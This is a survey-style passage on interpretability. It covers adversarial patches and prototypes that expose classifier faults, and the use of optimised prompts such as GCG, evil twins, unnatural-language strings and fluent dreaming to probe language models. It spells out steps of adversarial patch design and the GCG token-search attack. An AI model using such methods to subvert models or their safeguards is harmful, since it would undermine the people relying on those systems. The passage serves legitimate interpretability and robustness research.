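A patch that people can interpret may still fool the network for reasons they can't. When Casper, Nadeau and colleagues pasted real pictures of a target class into photographs at the same size, the network's average confidence in that class was only 0.24%. Successful generated patches must therefore contain something that an ordinary picture of the class lacks. The researchers used copy/paste tests, with the disguise terms switched off, to find out whether the visible part of a patch matters.

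1. Choose a source class and a target class, such as "bee" and "fly", and generate patches that turn bees into flies.
2. Look for a shape that the patches have in common. These patches contained coloured circles.
3. Find a natural object with that shape, such as a traffic light.
4. Paste a picture of the object into photographs of bees and run the classifier.

For one photograph, the network's prediction changed from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97% confidence. Blue objects made it misclassify Indian elephants as African ones.

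These examples are the best of a larger set. For most pairs of classes, the team tried ten natural pictures on 50 photographs and showed the six photographs with the largest effect. When Casper, Li and colleagues later automated the search with SNAFUE on a ResNet-18, the natural patches they found raised the share of bees labelled "fly" by 25 percentage points on average, and the increase for the elephants was 41 points. The associations therefore carried over to another network and to natural objects, but most of the altered photographs did not get the target label. Pasting real pictures into the photographs also produced scenes that seldom occur, such as a traffic light floating next to a bee.

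Casper, Nadeau and colleagues also made prototypes of the same classes. They found little resembling a traffic light in the fly prototypes, and no more blue in the African elephant prototypes than in the Indian elephant ones. A prototype is meant to show what is typical of flies, whereas the attack is designed to find what makes the network mistake a bee for a fly. When two classes share most of their features, the difference between them can be a small part of either prototype. However, the researchers judged the prototypes on their own and already knew from the attacks what to look for. A fairer comparison would give the two sets of images to different people and count the working attacks each group designed.

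### Faults that nobody planted

Feature visualisation led to similar discoveries when researchers used it to map a whole network instead of drawing one image per class. *Activation Atlas* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) combined it with a technique that places similar patterns of activation next to each other. Each image on the map stands for a common combination of active units. The map showed why adding a picture of a baseball can make a network label a grey whale as a great white shark.

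The baseball attack works with a natural object, so the hypothesis passed a copy/paste test. SNAFUE also found natural patches that raised the share of grey whales labelled "great white shark" by an average of 33 percentage points. As Carter and colleagues acknowledge, the map depends on the data used to build it, so it may omit combinations that are rare in that data.

Stock and Cisse (2017) used attacks to choose prototypes. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, they attacked ordinary ImageNet photographs in small steps and counted the steps needed to change the network's answer. Photographs that kept the right label after ten steps became prototypes. Those that lost it after one step became criticisms, as in MMD-critic, which pairs typical examples with badly represented ones.

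Stock and Cisse first asked people to assign a new photograph to one of six classes after seeing six examples of each. People were right 57.1% of the time with prototypes and criticisms chosen by the adversarial attack, 50.6% with those chosen by MMD-critic, and 49.8% with random photographs. If the 1,600 answers were spread evenly across the seven conditions, a gap as large as the one between the attack and random choice would arise by chance about one time in eight. Stock and Cisse say that adding criticisms always helped, but it lowered the scores for MMD-critic and for selection by the network's confidence. The task also tested how well people understood the classes, not whether they could predict the network's output.

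The selected photographs were more useful for finding a bias. About 53% of the training photographs for "basketball" included a Black person and 55% included a white person. Among the prototypes that Stock and Cisse inspected for a ResNet-101, 78% included a Black person and 44% included a white person. Among the criticisms, about 20% included a Black person and 90% included a white person. Stock and Cisse suspected that the network treated Black players as typical of basketball.

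Stock and Cisse tested this on pairs of similar photographs from the internet that differed visibly mainly in skin colour. The network labelled every photograph of a Black person "basketball" and gave the other photograph in each pair a different label. This confirms the hypothesis on photographs with nothing pasted into them. But they chose the pairs themselves and do not say how many they tried, so the result shows that the bias exists but not how large it is. The balanced training photographs do not explain the bias, and Stock and Cisse suggest that Black people may be more common in the basketball class than in others.

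In a separate experiment, Stock and Cisse showed people adversarial images and asked whether the network's new label was relevant. People agreed with 22% of the labels. ImageNet photographs often contain several objects, and an untargeted attack can change the label to another object in the picture. Agreement rose to 31% when people saw only the regions that an attribution method marked as important. Stock and Cisse count this as a benefit, because the regions sometimes reveal a real object, such as a tripod. In other cases, the cropped view merely made a label such as "honeycomb" seem plausible, so the explanation could also lead people to accept a mistake.

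*DiG-IN* finds faults by comparing two networks. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, adjust the inputs of Stable Diffusion, including the random noise it starts from and the encoded text prompt, to produce a realistic image x with a high value of

p_f(y|x) − p_g(y|x)

where p_f and p_g are the probabilities that two classifiers give to class y. Nakkiran's attack also looked for images that change one network's answer but not others'. The image generator now keeps the search among pictures that people can recognise.

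With CLIP as f and a classifier trained on ImageNet as g, the search produced images of waffles that CLIP labelled "waffle iron", stone bridges it labelled "steel arch bridge", and an ordinary spoon on a wooden table it labelled "wooden spoon". Augustin and colleagues then retrieved real pictures of these subjects from a large collection of internet images, and CLIP made the same mistakes. They attribute the errors to the way CLIP matches images with the words in a class name. The real pictures are especially convincing evidence of the errors because they were not edited, but there are too few to estimate how often the errors occur.

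The same method can raise or lower a single unit's activation. Earlier researchers had labelled one unit a misleading cue for "fiddler crab", and the resulting images suggested that it responds to sand. The method thus made a problem that researchers already suspected easier to see. Testing the classifier on photographs of empty beaches could show whether sand alone leads it to answer "fiddler crab".

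Selected prototypes can similarly expose faults in the data. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023) groups the photographs in a class by the concepts a network relied on and chooses a prototype for each group. For one of the eight "bucket" prototypes, the network relied strongly on cats, and the example images for another had a Chinese watermark. These are natural photographs, but they only suggest how the network would respond to a cat without a bucket, or to the watermark on a different object.

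### Whether planted faults resemble ordinary ones

Casper, Li and colleagues doubt that trojan results carry over directly to ordinary faults. Planting a trojan usually creates a strong association between the trigger and the network's answer, so trojans may be much easier to find. The competition report describes the test as a basic sanity check.

The experimenters also made the task easier by giving each method the class that the trojan affected. For trojans that worked on only one class of image, the attacks also used photographs of that class. A developer with no particular suspicion would have to inspect a thousand classes, or nearly a million pairs of classes, and most of the images would show only ordinary associations.

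Ordinary faults may be easier to find in one respect. A goldfish detector that relies on water has learned one of the strongest patterns in its training photographs, so water is likely to appear in its prototype. A fork is a weak and unrelated cue for "cicada", so the prototype may leave it out. But a viewer would notice a fork in a picture of a cicada and might see nothing wrong with water around a goldfish.

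The large SNAFUE experiments give a more direct indication, because they searched a ResNet-18 for faults that nobody had planted. For each of 5,000 pairs of easily confused classes, the search chose ten natural patches from a collection of 265,457 images. About 7% of these patches made the network switch to the target class for at least half of the photographs they were pasted into. For example, patches showing cats made the network classify envelopes as cartons, and patches showing young children made it classify tandem bicycles as tricycles.

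Unrelated classes were much harder. Casper, Li and colleagues tried to make a network classify photographs of clothing as traffic-related objects, since a vision system that mistakes a pedestrian for a traffic light could be dangerous. The generated patches usually worked on more than half of the photographs, but only one of 1,000 natural patches did. In the most successful case, which made the network classify suits as traffic lights, the generated patches worked 99% of the time and natural pictures of orange circles worked 23%. A person who saw the generated patches would correctly conclude that orange circles matter, but would greatly overestimate how often real ones fool the network.

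## Experiments with optimised prompts for language models

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and computes a logit for each token that could come next. Searching for a prompt that raises one of these logits is activation maximisation applied to text. The search has to work differently than it does for images because tokens cannot change in small steps as pixels can.

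### Why text is harder to search

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers in the smallest version of GPT-2. A program can follow gradients through the space of embeddings, but only 50,257 points in that space correspond to GPT-2's tokens, and the rest don't correspond to any text.

Suppose the current token lies at z = 0 on a line, a possible replacement lies at z = 1, and the logit changes by 2z − 3z² along the line. The gradient at z = 0 is 2, which predicts that the replacement will raise the logit by 2. But the logit rises only until z = 1/3, where there is no token, and the replacement lowers it by 1. Checking every prompt instead is impossible, because GPT-2's tokens allow about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens.

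Many methods use gradients only to suggest token replacements, which they then test. The most common is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an algorithm from research on adversarial attacks.

1. Start with a prompt of, say, ten tokens.
2. Use the gradient to estimate how each token on the list would change the score at each position, and keep the few hundred most promising.
3. Make many copies of the prompt, replacing one token in each copy with a promising one chosen at random.
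4. Run the model on every copy, keep the best, and return to step 2.

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, tested this algorithm on internal features of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Among the promising replacements, those with the best gradients were hardly more likely to help than the rest, though they produced a disproportionate share of the large gains. The outcome also depended on chance. Across three runs from the same starting prompt, the highest and lowest final activations typically differed by 20% of the feature's highest activation in a large collection of ordinary text.

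### Counting recurring tokens

In 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins searched GPT-2's embedding space for prompts that maximise the probability of a chosen completion. They used regularisation and pulled the prompts towards the embeddings of real tokens. They also repeated the search from many random starts and counted how often each token appeared in the results.

Counting how often a token recurs across searches helps to separate lasting associations from accidents of a single search. Rumbelow and Watkins attributed the recurring tokens for the completion " girl" to the state of the internet, taking the counts to reflect what the model had learned from its training text. That is plausible, but a token may also recur because the search method tends to select it whatever the completion. Cardoso and colleagues found that GCG's gradients overrate certain common tokens, and other search methods may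 have similar biases. Comparing the counts for " girl" with those for unrelated completions would help to distinguish the two causes.

The prompts read like gibberish because the search optimises only the probability of the completion, not grammar. The search can also raise that probability by exploiting the model's tendency to repeat unusual tokens. A commenter on Rumbelow and Watkins's post used a similar search to replace a few tokens in a paragraph about COVID. With "Majesty" and "74" in otherwise normal sentences, the model predicted " 74" as the next token with a probability above 99.5%. This reveals little else about the model, and penalising repetition made the task much harder.

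While grouping the embeddings into clusters, Rumbelow and Watkins also found a fault that nobody had planted. They noticed strange tokens such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", which ChatGPT repeated back as "distribute". They suspect that these tokens came from text used to compile the token list but hardly appeared in the training text, so the model never learned how to use them. The tokens stood out because they lay unusually close to the centre of all the embeddings; the optimised prompts did not reveal the fault directly.

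### Evil twins

An unreadable prompt can have nearly the same effect on a model as a readable one. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, gave Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, a readable prompt p\* and collected 100 responses. They then used GCG to find another prompt, p, that made the same responses as probable as possible. They measured the remaining difference as

average over responses d of [ log P(d | p\*) − log P(d | p) ]

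This estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two prompts lead to exactly the same probabilities.

For "Describe the star formation process", the search found a garbled string that included "cation of stars efect", with a divergence of 4.4. For comparison, Melamed and colleagues asked GPT-4 to guess the prompt from the responses. Its guess, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", had a divergence of 16.3. Over 100 prompts, 92% of the evil twins that started from GPT-4's guess came closer to the original than the guess did, compared with 54% of those that started from arbitrary tokens.

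The twin matches the original prompt only approximately. If the logarithms are natural, a divergence of 4.4 means that a typical response is about 80 times less probable with the twin than with the original. For GPT-4's guess, the factor is about 12 million. These factors apply to whole responses, so the difference for each token is much smaller.

Melamed and colleagues also gave 100 of the twins optimised for Vicuna to other models and had GPT-4 rate the responses from 1 to 3. GPT-4 gave the top rating to 75 of Gemini Pro's responses, 62 of its own and 36 of Claude 3 Haiku's, compared with 71 of Vicuna's. The twins therefore do not depend entirely on quirks of one model. However, they all started from GPT-4's readable guesses, so words left over from those guesses may explain part of the transfer.

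### Which tokens matter

An experiment by Melamed and colleagues counts against the idea that a twin works because of a few meaningful words, with the rest as padding. When they replaced one token at a time with a marker for an unknown token, the model's output generally changed more for the twins than for the original prompts.

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, studied optimised prompts in more detail by deleting tokens and trying thousands of replacements. They recorded how Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, continued text from Wikipedia, then searched for ten-token prompts that produced exactly the same continuations. They analysed 208 successful prompts.

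In 73.2% of these prompts, Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete at least one token without changing the continuation. They then replaced each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most common tokens. Half of the tokens had 15 or fewer substitutes that preserved the continuation, but the average was 303 because some had many more. The researchers call the tokens with many substitutes "fillers" and the others "key tokens". Substitutes for key tokens usually had related meanings, such as "Irish" for "Ireland".

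The prompt's last token was the most important. Changing it almost always ruined the continuation, and it usually formed a natural word pair with the continuation's first token. Order also mattered, as shuffling all the tokens except the last lowered the average similarity to the original continuation to 0.06, on a scale where identical text scores 1.

Some token replacements changed the continuation in an understandable way. When "Toronto" replaced "Phoenix" in one garbled prompt, "the largest city in Arizona" became "the largest city in Canada". But among replacements that changed a single word of the continuation, the new prompt token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one in only 59% of cases.

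The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Melamed and colleagues used one unusual replacement and measured any shift in the probabilities. Rakotonirina and colleagues looked only at the model's most likely continuation, which can stay the same while the probabilities shift.

People can partly recognise the important tokens. The four researchers labelled each token as important or unimportant after seeing the prompt and its continuation. The tokens they labelled important had a median of 2 substitutes, compared with 15 for the others. But the researchers were experts and already knew the output, much like viewers who see a prototype with its class name. Nobody had to predict a continuation from the prompt alone.

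Ordinary text had similar properties. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete an average of 61% of the tokens in the original Wikipedia passages without changing Pythia's continuation, often leaving a list of disconnected words. Garbled prompts may therefore work through the same mechanisms as readable ones, but contain fewer of the words people need to understand them.

### Unnatural languages

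Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, looked for garbled strings that carry the content of a passage. They shuffled the passage's words, inserted exclamation marks, and then altered the string with a search like GCG to maximise the probability that Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B would translate it back into the original.

They then asked five other models readable questions about the strings. One set of passages described invented entities, so the models could not answer from memory. The other was 100 simple arithmetic problems.

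| Questions | Model | Original text | Shuffled words | Unnatural string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | GPT-4o | 98% | 61% | 88% |
| Invented facts | Average of five | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Arithmetic | GPT-4o | 95% | 25% | 53% |
| Arithmetic | Average of five | 88% | 27% | 54% |

The search started from the shuffled words, so it must have added something that models other than Vicuna and Mistral could use. But the strings also contained parts that a person could recognise. The unnatural version of a problem about starfish still contained "seastar", "starfish", "arms" and the numbers 5, 7 and 14. Duan and colleagues conclude that models filter out the irrelevant tokens and infer the meaning from the remaining words. A test with human readers would show how well people can do the same.

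Duan and colleagues also trained models on such strings, much as Ilyas and colleagues had trained networks on perturbed images to look for non-robust features. Duan's group replaced the instructions in 1,000 instruction-answer pairs with unnatural versions and kept the answers readable. In a standard comparison of chat responses, these models won 49.7% of the time on average against models trained on readable instructions, where 50% would mean equal quality.

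That near-tie is weaker evidence than it appears, because a model can learn a great deal from the readable answers alone. On a set of common-sense questions, Llama-3-8B scored 57.9% after training with unnatural instructions and 60.4% after training with empty ones. The results for the larger Llama-3-70B support the claim better, at 69.3% with unnatural instructions and 55.9% with empty ones.

### Fluent dreaming

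Researchers who want readable prompts usually add a regulariser for fluency. In *Fluent dreaming for language models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) looked for the prompt t with the highest

f(t) − λ · (average cross-entropy of the tokens in t)

where f is the activation or logit of interest. The cross-entropy is high when a language model finds each token improbable given the ones before it. Its exponential, the perplexity, is about 40 for a typical 12-token passage of Pythia's training text.

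No single λ suits every feature, so Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO) keeps eight prompts, each with a different value of λ. In each round, it creates 32 variants of every prompt, using gradients as GCG does, and selects the best variant for each λ. This produces a series of prompts that range from fluent to garbled.

The table shows part of such a series for Pythia-12B, with "dog" as the target next token. The lead is the logit of "dog" minus the highest logit of any other token. Thompson and colleagues banned the word "dog" from the prompts because the search otherwise often just repeated it.

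| Prompt | Lead of "dog" | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a | −1.58 | 72 |
| animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your | 0.97 | 91 |
| canine not running is shown by 1. >The | 3.24 | 208 |
| canine not running="{{ shown standing1. > The | 4.57 | 6,718 |

Replacing "a" with "your" was enough to make "dog" the most probable next word, another example of the importance of the last token. The word "canine" remains while the text around it breaks down, which suggests that it contributes to the logit and doesn't only make the prompt more fluent. But EPO regularly discards all but one prompt and restarts from that one. Prompts in a series can therefore derive from the same earlier prompt, so a word that recurs in independent runs is better evidence.

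Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on one neuron in Pythia-12B. The highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so a single run can easily miss what a neuron responds to. Above an activation of 5, nearly all the prompts contained phrases such as "for example" or "i.e.", the Spanish word "ejemplo", or misspellings such as "exmaple". Combinations such as "ie for example" activated the neuron especially strongly, and some of these would be unlikely to turn up in a search of existing text. At a cross-entropy of 4, close to that of ordinary text, the prompts produced activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the best examples from 500 million tokens of training text.

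Many unrelated prompts also activated the neuron at levels below 5. Someone who saw only the prompts that activated it most strongly would therefore understand it correctly but incompletely. For another neuron, even the prompts with the strongest activations had no clear theme.

### What fluency adds

In images, a regulariser or an image generator can add details that the network under study does not use. A fluency penalty creates a similar problem in prompts. Thompson and colleagues measured fluency with Pythia-12B, the model they were studying, so the readable phrasing at least came from that model. But the phrasing may reflect what the whole model learned about English rather than what a single neuron responds to.

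To distinguish the tokens that activated a neuron from those that mainly made the prompt fluent, the researchers tried 32 replacements for each token of a finished prompt and recorded how far the activation fell. For a neuron in layer 2, only the tokens near the end of "HRC) and other discoursing agencies. In Chap" mattered much. The earlier words made the prompt more fluent but revealed little about the neuron.

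Penalising unnatural text can make an optimised prompt less faithful to the original. When Melamed and colleagues added such a penalty to their search, the optimised prompts contained fewer strange tokens, but those found without it matched the original prompt better in 70% of comparisons. ContextBench, a 2025 benchmark described by Cardoso and colleagues, includes a method that keeps the tokens with the highest activation and has a second language model rewrite the text around them. The rewritten words then come from outside the model under study, as details may in an image generated with a diffusion model.

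Cardoso and colleagues tested whether fluency in optimised prompts helps people. They optimised prompts to activate feature directions that sparse autoencoders had found in Gemma 2 2B. Three raters, including one member of the research team, scored prompts for 60 features from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches real examples). Adding a fluency penalty to GCG made no significant difference to the scores. Prompts with higher activations tended to get higher scores even without the penalty (correlation 0.645).

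This result counts against the assumption that a prompt must be fluent to be informative, but the raters judged only one penalty strength, λ = 1. Most of the features came from the last layers, where activations tend to be large, so the penalty may have been too weak to matter. Stronger penalties lowered the activations.

Cardoso and colleagues' method, ADAPT, builds its starting prompts from tokens to which the model assigns high probability, then alternates between GCG's replacements and replacements drawn from the model's predictions. It reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of 486 features and than EPO on 78.6%. The raters also gave its prompts significantly higher scores. Cardoso and colleagues take this as evidence that maximising activation recovers meaningful patterns. However, ADAPT favours likely tokens at several stages and adds a fluency penalty later in the search, so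 higher activations may not be the only reason for the better scores.

The raters also saw a written explanation of each feature and real examples that activate it, so they judged whether a prompt fitted a pattern they already knew. In a forward-simulation test, they would see only the prompt and predict which of two new sentences activates the feature more.
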